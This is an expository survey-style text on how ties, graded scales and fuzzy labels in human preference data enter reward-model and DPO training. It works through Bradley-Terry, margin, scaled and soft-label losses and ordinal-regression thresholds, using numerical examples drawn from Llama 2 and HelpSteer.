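# Ties, Graded Scales and Fuzzy Labels in Human Preference Data for Language Models

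## How a side-by-side judgement becomes a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Later training steers them toward answers that people like. For this, developers collect preference data, in which each record is a person's judgement between two answers to the same prompt. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these records to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Public leaderboards also use this kind of judgement to rank finished models.

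Most records of side-by-side judgements keep only which answer won. The record is the same whether the annotator was torn, found both answers useless, or slightly preferred the winner. Researchers have tried richer labels: a tie button, grades such as "slightly better", the share of people who agree, and degrees of support and opposition taken from fuzzy set theory. This section first explains how training uses the ordinary label, because what the richer labels could add depends on that.

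### From the screen to the label

In side-by-side annotation, a person compares two answers to the same prompt. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, compares its own models with competitors'. The annotator reads the prompt and both answers, scores each answer separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), may tick common kinds of failure, and then picks one of five options, from "Completion A is much better" through "Tie" to "Completion B is much better". Cohere shuffles the order of the answers because people can favor one side of the screen. To compute a win rate, it merges "much better" with "slightly better" and counts a tie as half a win. Using the full scale did not change the ranking of the models, but Cohere kept the five options because they made annotators more confident in their ratings.

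*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes early work at Anthropic that used an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so annotators had to take a side. Before training, the researchers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser, which discarded the strength of the preference. This reduction is still the most common practice. The simplest interface has two buttons and is a forced choice, meaning that the annotator must pick exactly one option and cannot record doubt or accept several options.

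*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pair that is easy to judge. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The annotator picks the polite answer, which adds a triple (x, y_w, y_l) to the dataset, where x is the prompt, y_w the winning answer and y_l the losing one. Lambert notes that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

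### From the label to a loss

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to answer y on prompt x, and d for the reward difference, the first answer's score minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952, is the assumption that the first answer wins with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

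The symbol ≻ means "beats", and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score on the same prompt.

Zeng and colleagues derive this curve by modelling a noisy judge. In each comparison, the judge perceives the true reward of each answer plus a random error, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the first answer wins with probability exactly σ(d).

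Suppose the first answer's reward is higher than the second's by d = log 3, or about 1.10 (logarithms are natural throughout). Then e to the power −d is 1/3, and the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. We will use this pair as the example for every labelling scheme.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average over the dataset of

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

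The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked the first answer in the running example, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.288. If the annotator picked the second, it is −log 0.25 = 1.386. Training then changes the network's parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the annotator choices it had rated unlikely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It gives each answer an implicit score,

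$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

and its loss for one triple is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the language model being trained, with parameters θ, writes answer y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The positive number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss is the reward-model loss with s_θ in place of r, so DPO also fits a Bradley-Terry model.

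For the running pair, with β = 0.1, an implicit reward difference of log 3 means that the odds of the winner against the loser have grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, relative to the reference model. Small shifts on each token (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) can produce a factor this large, because an answer may run to hundreds of tokens and the shifts multiply together.

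### Why the scores keep moving apart

Suppose one annotator judged the running pair once and chose the first answer. The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), so a larger d always lowers the loss, at a slower and slower rate:

| Reward difference d | Win probability | Loss if the first answer won | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
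| log 9 ≈ 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| log 99 ≈ 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The slope does not reach zero in any row. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that a hard label sets the target probability at 1, which the sigmoid reaches only at an infinite reward difference. The target is 1 even if the annotator hesitated for a minute over two nearly identical drafts.

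Suppose 100 people compare the two answers in the running example and 75 choose the first. When the score difference d is log 3, each of those 75 choices pushes the scores apart with strength 0.25, and each of the other 25 pushes them together with strength 0.75. Both totals are 18.75, so the scores settle there. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a term measuring how far the model's win probabilities are from the true ones. With enough data, the minimum therefore matches the true probabilities, provided some set of scores can produce them. If no scores can, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, training finds the closest fit.

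Hard labels are therefore a problem when each pair has few of them. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample. For the running pair, three annotators will all choose the first answer with probability 0.75³, about 0.42. With one annotator, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. A pair that splits people 51 to 49 should have a reward difference of 0.04, but a single label gives it the same infinite target as the polite and rude replies to the professor.

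In practice the scores do not grow without limit. The network shares its parameters across all pairs, so opposite clicks on similar pairs have some of the same effect as repeated votes on one pair, and developers stop training early. Lambert gives one pass over the data as the usual limit for reward models. However, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, reports that the reward model overfit in a single pass when the researchers took pairs from people's rankings of four to nine answers per prompt and shuffled them into one dataset.

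DPO has less protection here because it has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in RLHF end up underfitted, giving finite scores where the data imply infinite ones, and that this underfitting keeps the final language model near its reference model. In DPO, if one answer always wins in the data, the optimum gives the loser zero probability, whatever the value of β. Lambert adds that DPO training rewards only the gap between the two answers, which can widen while the probability of both falls.

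### What one click can hide

The discussion so far has covered only how strongly a label should affect training. Annotators may also have different reasons for their choices, and the example of the student with the late assignment can illustrate each reason with a pair of responses.

Suppose a student is given two drafts that both apologise politely and offer a new date, one opening with "I apologize" and the other with "I am sorry". These drafts are equally good. If one answer instead told the student to invent a death in the family and the other said to ignore the email, the two would be equally bad. Under a Bradley-Terry model, both pairs should end up with a score difference of d = 0, so treating them alike may do a reward model little harm. But anyone deciding which answers to imitate would want to know whether the tied answers were good or bad.

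The annotation instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, include separate "Both good" and "Both bad" buttons, plus a third for an incomprehensible prompt. People seem able to use such labels. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators sorted the same 100 pairs using four labels. Each called 18 to 23 pairs equally good and 18 to 30 equally bad, and all three agreed on the label for 70 pairs. They had a protocol with four set axes of comparison, which surely helped.

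Two answers can also balance because each is better in a different way. A short draft that is ready to send is more convenient, but a long explanation of how to ask for an extension teaches more. An annotator may see both facts and have no rule for trading them off. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) had people compare mathematical proofs on five dimensions separately, and they regularly preferred one proof on some dimensions and its rival on the rest. A single overall choice would not have recorded this. A tie on one dimension mostly meant that the proofs were close there, and rarely that the annotator was undecided.

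An annotator may also choose a tie because they cannot tell which answer is better, even if the difference is large. For example, one answer states that the university accepts work up to five days late without penalty, the other says ten, and the annotator does not know the rule. Many tie options include this case. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the zero level covers both answers that are approximately equal and an annotator who is unsure. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, a tie signals a problem with the answers or with judging them more than it signals equal quality. Annotators were instructed to use "Both are equal" only if they could not analyse the answers or if both were garbage, and to pick a winner if both were good.

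Forced choice does limited harm if unsure annotators pick each answer equally often, because over many labels their choices balance out at d = 0. But unsure annotators may favor one kind of answer. The clearest evidence for this comes from language models, so it only suggests that people might do the same. When one test in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the "uncertain" option, almost all the uncertain answers turned into "yes". *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 language models for their stated preferences and included the options "equal preference" and "depends". The models chose one of these two between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and a forced choice would have recorded all of those answers as firm preferences. Human annotators have their own biases, such as favoring longer answers, and shuffling the order of the answers doesn't remove them.

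Everything described above can occur within one person's judgement, but disagreement requires a group. Suppose one draft explains the student's illness in detail and the other keeps it private. Some annotators firmly favour candour and others privacy. If they split evenly, d = 0, the same as for the two interchangeable apologies, even though nobody hesitated. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the win probability as the share of people who prefer the first answer, so 0.75 means three people in four. For Zeng and colleagues' noisy judge, 0.75 can instead describe one person who would choose differently on another day. Both occur. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Their preferences were less stable for pairs they had first marked "slightly better". A dataset with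 one judgement per pair cannot distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

The last case is a small but certain preference. Suppose two drafts are identical except that one misspells "assignment". Everyone picks the clean one every time, though they would all say the difference hardly matters. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this because it ties the size of a preference to how consistently people choose, so a unanimous preference has to be an enormous one. Kim and colleagues rely on the same link when they say that a marginal preference should have a win probability far below 1. That is often true, and the drop in consistency for "slightly better" judgements fits it, but the misspelling example shows that it is an assumption about people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that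 labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement about values, and that the model is useful because its loss is simple.

Justifying a richer label means answering three questions. What does the annotator enter, and which of these states does that entry distinguish? What must be true of people for the loss to treat the entry correctly? Have studies measured whether annotators use the label consistently, whether the reward model predicts new choices better, or only whether a benchmark score went up?

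## Graded preferences in Llama 2 and HelpSteer: margins, weights and soft labels

For its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, Meta asked annotators which of two answers was better and by how much. Nvidia later did the same for two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The two companies used different methods to turn phrases such as "slightly better" into numbers that a loss function can use.

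### What the annotators entered

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's models, describes a forced choice followed by a grade. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and picked the one they preferred. They then graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade covers both tiny differences and cases where the annotator didn't know, so two interchangeable apologies can get the same label as two claims about university rules that the annotator couldn't check. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in fourteen batches, and the share with the lowest grade rose sharply as the models improved. To compare its finished models with competitors, Meta used three annotators per pair and a seven-point scale. Its midpoint, "About the same", let annotators record a tie, which they couldn't do in the training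 data.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators from the labelling company Scale AI judge each pair of answers. Annotators first rated each answer separately on attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, then placed the pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, because the researchers wanted to discourage neutral ratings and make annotators look harder at small differences. A separate option, "Neither response is valid", covered pairs in which both answers were too bad for a meaningful preference.

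Annotators were instructed to use "slightly better" when both answers were equally correct and followed the prompt equally well, and the difference was minor or a matter of taste. They were to rate a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one. If they saw a tie, they were to prefer the shorter answer, so some "slightly better" labels reflect this length rule rather than a preference. Some annotators still wrote in their justifications that the answers were equal.

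For each pair, Wang and colleagues then kept the three annotations closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three kept annotations differed by more than two points. They also excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs that rounded to 0, which left 7,118 pairs.

Agreement was measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements most. It was 0.489 on the raw labels, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. The raw figure is the better measure of how consistently people use the scale, because much of the rise comes from the filter selecting annotations that agree.

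The filter also removes all disagreement about the winner. Three annotations within two points of each other can favor different answers only if they include both −1 and +1, and the average then rounds to 0, which excludes the pair. In every pair that reaches training, the remaining annotations therefore favor the same answer. A final label of "slightly better" normally means that at least two of the three annotators gave the lowest grade and the third went at most one grade higher. The running pair, on which one person in four prefers the second answer, would either be excluded or look unanimous.

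*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scale and nearly the same filter to a larger collection of 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those judging science questions had relevant degrees, those judging code had work experience, and those judging languages other than English were fluent in them. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. New instructions tied each grade to the gap between the two answers' overall helpfulness ratings: at most one point for "slightly better", one or two for "better", and at least two for "much better". These ranges overlap, so a one-point gap could be graded "slightly better" or "better".

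Annotators used the grades differently across the dataset. In the general, science and code subsets, the final labels cluster around −2 and +2, while in the multilingual subset, whose labels came from the company Translated, they cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences than Translated did, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI's annotators also labelled HelpSteer2, where the labels cluster around 0, and the code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. "Better" may mean different things in different subsets, which is a problem for any loss that gives the word a fixed value.

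### Three ways to put a grade into the loss

Let the first answer be the winner, so that d is the winner's score minus the loser's. Llama 2's margin loss subtracts a number m from the reward difference before applying the sigmoid. HelpSteer2's scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m. A soft label replaces the target probability of 1 with a smaller number p:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(d - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(d),$$

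$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d).$$

Developers set the margins, weights and soft labels by hand. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, from strongest to weakest, and smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used 3, 2 and 1 for their three grades, both as margins and as weights. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example soft labels for four grades, and credit the soft-label approach to Gunter and colleagues (2024).

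Suppose an annotator calls the first answer in the running example "slightly better", and the model already gives it a reward log 3 higher than the second answer's, so its predicted win probability is 0.75.

- With a margin of 1, the loss is −log σ(1.10 − 1) = 0.645.
- With a weight of 1, the loss is the ordinary 0.288.
- With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is −0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562.

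The sizes of these losses can't be compared directly. The soft-label loss can never fall below 0.562 for this label, however good the model is. What matters for training is the slope with respect to d, which is −(1 − σ(d − m)) for the margin loss, −m(1 − σ(d)) for the scaled loss and σ(d) − p for the soft label. A negative slope means that training widens the gap between the scores, and a positive slope means that training narrows it:

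| Reward difference d | Margin of 1 | Weight of 1 | Soft label of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| log 3 ≈ 1.10 | −0.48 | −0.25 | 0 |
| log 9 ≈ 2.20 | −0.23 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| log 99 ≈ 4.60 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.24 |

Only the soft-label loss is at its minimum when the gap is log 3. The other two losses have no minimum at any finite gap for a single label, so they keep widening it. The margin loss pushes harder than the ordinary loss, even though the annotator said the difference was small. With a margin, a "slightly better" label pushes less strongly than a "much better" label, but at least as strongly as a label that records only which response won.

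The margin also changes the result when many people judge the same pair. Suppose 100 people all choose "slightly better", 75 of them for the first answer and 25 for the second. Under the ordinary loss, the score gap d settles at log 3, which corresponds to a win probability of 0.75. With a margin of 1, it settles at 1.78, which corresponds to 0.86. A developer who used the Bradley-Terry model to convert these scores to probabilities would therefore overestimate how many people prefer the first answer.

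Multiplying the loss for a vote by 3 has the same effect as counting that vote three times. If all 100 people report the same strength of preference, every vote gets the same weight and the gap between the two scores stays at log 3. If the 75 say "much better" and the 25 say "slightly better", the weights turn 75 votes against 25 into 225 against 25, and the gap becomes log 9. The scaled loss gives people with strong preferences more influence than people with weak ones. The gap therefore no longer estimates how often people prefer the first answer, though the scores may still be a reasonable way to choose answers.

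With a soft label p, the loss for each grade is lowest at a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). For Afsharrad and colleagues' example values, these gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. A finite target stops training from widening the gap endlessly, which solves that problem provided that a weaker preference means a less predictable choice. This condition fails for the two drafts that differ only in one misspelled word. Under the HelpSteer3 instructions, the clean draft should get "slightly better", and a soft label of 0.75 would treat that grade as if one person in four favoured the misspelling. Reading a grade as the share of people who agree needs separate justification, which a later section examines.

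Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses includes a model of how people choose a grade, so there is no theoretical basis for deciding whether "much better" should get a margin of 2 or 3. Developers also have to choose the values again whenever the scale changes. The alternative Afsharrad and colleagues propose, covered in the next section, learns the cut-points between grades from the data.

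### What the first tests found

Meta trained its helpfulness reward model with each set of margins and measured how often the model gave the annotator's chosen answer the higher score. *Llama 2* reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
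| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Margins raised accuracy most on the clearest pairs, by up to 1.6 points, and raised the average by at most half a point. Accuracy differed much more between grades than between losses. That suggests the annotators' grades carried information about how predictable a choice was, even though using them to set margins improved accuracy only slightly. The large margins also split the reward scores into two clumps, one high and one low. Meta's researchers thought this might be a risk, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in how rewards are distributed.

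For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Models trained from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 91.5 with either the ordinary or the margin loss, and 92.7 with the scaled loss. The scaled loss did better on difficult chat questions and on safety, but worse than the ordinary loss on mathematics and code. When the researchers started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7.

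These differences are modest, and part of a one-point gap could come from selection, because Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate and reported checkpoint for each loss by its RewardBench score. Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. The best of these scores fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they put back the pairs with widely spread annotations.

HelpSteer2-Preference explains the advantage of the scaled loss by comparing loss values. Suppose an annotator says "much better" and the model already prefers the right answer by d = 1. The margin loss is then 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94, and the paper argues that such a high margin loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. But the slopes at that point are −0.88 and −0.81, so both losses widen the gap d at nearly the same rate.

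The larger difference comes when the model is badly wrong. If it scores the losing answer 3 points higher, the slope of the margin loss is almost −1, its limit, while the slope of the scaled loss is −2.86. Training with the scaled loss therefore focuses more on correcting mistakes on clear pairs. Wang and colleagues add that annotators probably make more errors on slight preferences, so giving those labels less weight should also reduce noise.

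The advantage disappeared when the researchers put the same changes into DPO. The ordinary, margin and scaled versions had win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison with a reference model, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, and these differences were also well within the margin of error. HelpSteer3's reward models used the scaled loss because of the RewardBench results.

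### Llama 3 keeps only the clear wins

A year after Llama 2, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Annotators still chose among four grades, now "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". For both reward modelling and DPO, Meta used the grades only to filter the pairs, keeping those with the top two grades and treating them alike.

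Anthropic had earlier used a milder filter, which excluded only the comparisons with the weakest available preference. *Decoding Alignment*, a 2025 survey of how developers set values and handle data, quotes the description of this filter from Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper.

Meta explained its decision about the margin but said little about why it discarded the labels. The Llama 2 results suggest a reason. On "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, the reward model agreed with the annotator only about 55% of the time, barely above chance, and annotators also agreed with one another less when answers were similar. A company that can collect very large amounts of data may lose little by leaving such labels out. Llama 3's annotators could also edit the chosen answer to improve it, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. The edits added new comparisons without requiring annotators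 to grade tiny differences.

Discarding weakly graded pairs has drawbacks that a reward model's accuracy on clear pairs won't reveal. As models improve, more pairs receive weak grades, so the filter removes a growing share of the annotations. It also removes evidence that two answers are close. In the running example, a soft label of 0.75 pulls the gap between the two scores back toward log 3 whenever it drifts away, and discarding the pair removes that correction.

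The filter can also bias the balance between the two answers. Suppose that of the 75 people who prefer the first answer, 30 call it "better" or stronger, while only 5 of the 25 who prefer the second feel that strongly. The remaining votes favor the first answer 6 to 1, and the scores end up 1.79 apart instead of 1.10.

### Margins that depend on the prompt

Each of these schemes gives a grade the same value on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, September 2026) adds a second number, a scale q that depends on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a noisy judge, and q is larger on prompts where the judgements are noisier. The first answer then wins with probability σ(d/q). For the running pair, q = 2 lowers the win probability from 0.75 to 0.63, and q = 1/2 raises it to 0.90.

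The researchers tried two ways of combining the scale with a margin. Here d is DPO's implicit reward difference and m is the grade's margin, including a constant that sets its overall size:

$$L_{\text{WR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{d - m}{q}\right), \qquad L_{\text{AO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{q} - m\right).$$

In the whole-residual version (WR), the scale changes how steep the loss is around the margin but doesn't move the margin. With m = 1 on the running pair, the slope is −0.24 for q = 2 and −0.90 for q = 1/2, compared with −0.48 for a plain margin. In the advantage-only version (AO), the scale moves the margin, so d must exceed 2 on a prompt with q = 2 but only 0.5 on a prompt with q = 1/2. Training with either version still widens a gap of log 3.

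Most prompts in the data have only one pair of answers, which is not enough to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. The researchers therefore split the prompts into five groups and trained five pilot models with ordinary margins, each on four of the groups. Each pilot scored the pairs in the group it had not seen. A small network then learned to predict the scale q, between 1/2 and 2, from features of the prompt. It tends to give a larger scale to prompts where the pilots fall short of the margin and a smaller one where they exceed it. The researchers then froze this network and trained the final model.

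Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that q measures annotators' uncertainty, since it may also reflect a hard task, an unclear request or some other error in the pilots. Answer length can also distort q, because DPO's implicit score sums contributions from every token. Their third version therefore divides each answer's score by its token count, both when learning the scale and when training the final model.

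The main experiments trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. A separate reward model, Skywork, compared their answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the win rates were as follows, with 50% meaning no improvement:

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned scale (WR) | 59.4% | 55.8% |
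| Margins and length normalisation, q = 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| SimPO (length normalisation, no grades) | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margin Matching Preference Optimization (soft targets) | 48.9% | 45.8% |

The 800-prompt results are the fairer test, because the researchers used the 400 prompts to choose the winning version. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, that version had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 17.8% for the same method with q fixed at 1. On HelpSteer2, with the smaller model and 224 prompts, it won 64.7% of comparisons with DPO, close to SimPO's 63.0%.

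The full method's lead over DPO is too large for the choice of test prompts to explain. But every result comes from a single training seed, the judges were models, and the researchers did not tune the competing methods exhaustively. The limited tuning matters for the soft targets, which did worse than ordinary DPO here even though they are the only method in the table that gives the model a signal when a gap is wide enough. The pilots also need extra computing power.

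There is little evidence in the table that the grades produced the gain. On the 800 prompts, margins with length normalisation did no better than SimPO, which ignores grades, and the large improvement came only with the learned scale. The network learned that scale from the distance between the pilots' scores and the grades' margins, so it is impossible to tell from these win rates how much of the improvement would remain without the grades.

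## Learning where one grade ends and the next begins: ordinal regression

Margin, scaled and soft-label losses all require someone to decide in advance what numerical value to give a grade such as "better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate this from the data using ordinal regression, a statistical method for answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them, such as survey replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

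The statistical method is older than language models. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, credits Agresti with adapting ordinal regression to graded comparisons in 1992, and mentions later uses in taste tests of drinks and studies of cigarette brands. Afsharrad and colleagues call their framework the first principled one for graded preferences, but given this earlier work, that can be true only of reward models.

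### From a reward difference to seven labels

Like the Bradley-Terry model, the ordered logit model assumes a judge who perceives the reward difference d plus a random error. It replaces Bradley-Terry's single cut-point at zero with several, called thresholds. Six thresholds divide the line into seven intervals, one for each label from −3 to +3, and the judge reports the label of the interval that contains the perceived difference. Positive labels here favor the first answer, the reverse of HelpSteer's numbering.

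If a label's interval runs from a to b, its probability is

$$P(\text{label} \mid d) = \sigma(b-d) - \sigma(a-d).$$

The first term is the probability that the perceived difference is below b, and the second that it is below a. The lowest interval has no lower end, so its second term is 0. The highest has no upper end, so its first term is 1.

Take the running pair, with d = log 3, and suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. These values are only an illustration. The last two columns show the loss if an annotator chooses the label, and the slope of that loss with respect to d:

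| Label | Interval | Probability | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | below −3 | 0.016 | 4.12 | +0.98 |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | 0.053 | 2.94 | +0.91 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.099 | 2.31 | +0.76 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.186 | 1.68 | +0.48 |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.244 | 1.41 | +0.05 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.271 | 1.31 | −0.47 |
| +3 | above 3 | 0.130 | 2.04 | −0.87 |

The judge still perceives the first answer as better with probability 0.75, but some of those perceived differences are below the 0.5 threshold and so become ties. About 65% of labels favor the first answer, 17% favor the second, and 19% are ties.

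The thresholds describe how people use the scale. Cattelan points out that the model gives the probability of each label for two equally good items, which shows how readily people choose that label when there is no real difference. With the thresholds above, people would call two equally good answers a tie about a quarter of the time, and would call one of them "much better" 9% of the time.

### Two losses for one set of thresholds

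The first loss that Afsharrad and colleagues propose is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's label. Its slope with respect to d is 1 − σ(a − d) − σ(b − d), which is zero when d lies halfway between the two thresholds. In the running example, a "slightly better" label therefore pulls the gap toward 1, a "better" label pulls it toward 2.25, and a tie pulls it toward 0. If many people judged the pair and their labels followed the probabilities in the table, these pulls would cancel and the gap would stay at log 3.

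Only the strongest grades lack a finite target. For +3 the loss is −log σ(d − 3), which is Llama 2's margin loss with the top threshold as the margin. The likelihood loss thus keeps a margin for "much better" and adds an upper limit on d for the weaker grades.

This helps with the two drafts that differ by one misspelled word. If everyone calls the clean draft "slightly better", the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap, while the likelihood loss settles on a gap of 1. But at that gap the model assigns "slightly better" a probability of only about a quarter, even though every annotator chose it. The model gets the size of the preference right but cannot represent how consistent people are, because it assumes the same amount of noise for every pair.

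The second loss, called the all-threshold loss, adds one term for each threshold instead of modeling a judge. The term is −log σ(d − t) if the label places the gap above threshold t, and −log σ(t − d) if the label places it below. The two losses differ most on large errors. Suppose an annotator calls the second answer of the running pair "much better". The likelihood loss is 4.12 with a slope of 0.98, and its slope can never exceed 1. The all-threshold loss is 10.26 with a slope of 3.92, because the gap is on the wrong side of four of the six thresholds. The larger slope corrects serious mistakes faster, but it also makes a careless label more harmful.

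The all-threshold formula printed in the paper puts one threshold on the wrong side for positive labels, so a tie and "slightly better" share an interval. If the training code had the same error, the results below understate how well this loss performs.

Both losses would also work for DPO if its implicit reward difference replaced d. Afsharrad and colleagues give the formulas but leave the experiments to later work.

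### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Suppose an annotator called the first answer of the running pair "slightly better", so the gap of log 3 is already in the right interval. Multiplying every reward and every threshold by 10 raises the gap to 10.99, which is still in the right interval, now 5 to 15. The probability of the label rises from 0.244 to 0.980, although the model has learned nothing new about the answers.

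Afsharrad and colleagues prove in general that if every training pair lies in its correct interval, scaling everything up always lowers the loss, so the best solution is infinitely large. A single hard label causes the same problem in the Bradley-Terry model. Disagreement would stop the growth, because a pair in the wrong interval adds more to the loss as the scale increases. But HelpSteer provides one combined label per pair, and a large network can fit most of these labels. In a HelpSteer3 run, the model eventually matched about 85% of its training labels exactly.

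To stop the growth, the researchers added a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They also stored the logarithm of the distance between neighbouring thresholds, which prevented thresholds from crossing during training. With λ = 0, thresholds and rewards kept growing. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled early. With λ = 0.1, they stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. Rewards became unreliable during the jumps, so the researchers excluded checkpoints from those periods.

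The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset, so developers still have to tune a number by hand, though only one rather than one per grade. λ also affects how far apart the thresholds end up, so a learned threshold of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. The relative spacing of the thresholds is more informative.

### What symmetric thresholds assume

In the symmetric version, each negative threshold mirrors a positive one, as in the running example. Three numbers fix all six thresholds, and swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the label. The asymmetric version learns all six thresholds separately. Afsharrad and colleagues motivate it with psychological findings such as loss aversion, and suggest that annotators may be more cautious about strongly endorsing an answer than strongly criticising it.

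This argument is weak for side-by-side annotation. Calling the first answer much better means the same as calling the second much worse, and which answer comes first is usually arbitrary, so only an effect of position can make the thresholds asymmetric. HelpSteer2 may contain a small position effect. Wang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They could not tell whether annotators favored the answer they had read last or whether stronger models had more often supplied the second answer. Asymmetric thresholds could account for a bias toward the answer read last, but the rewards should reflect a difference in quality.

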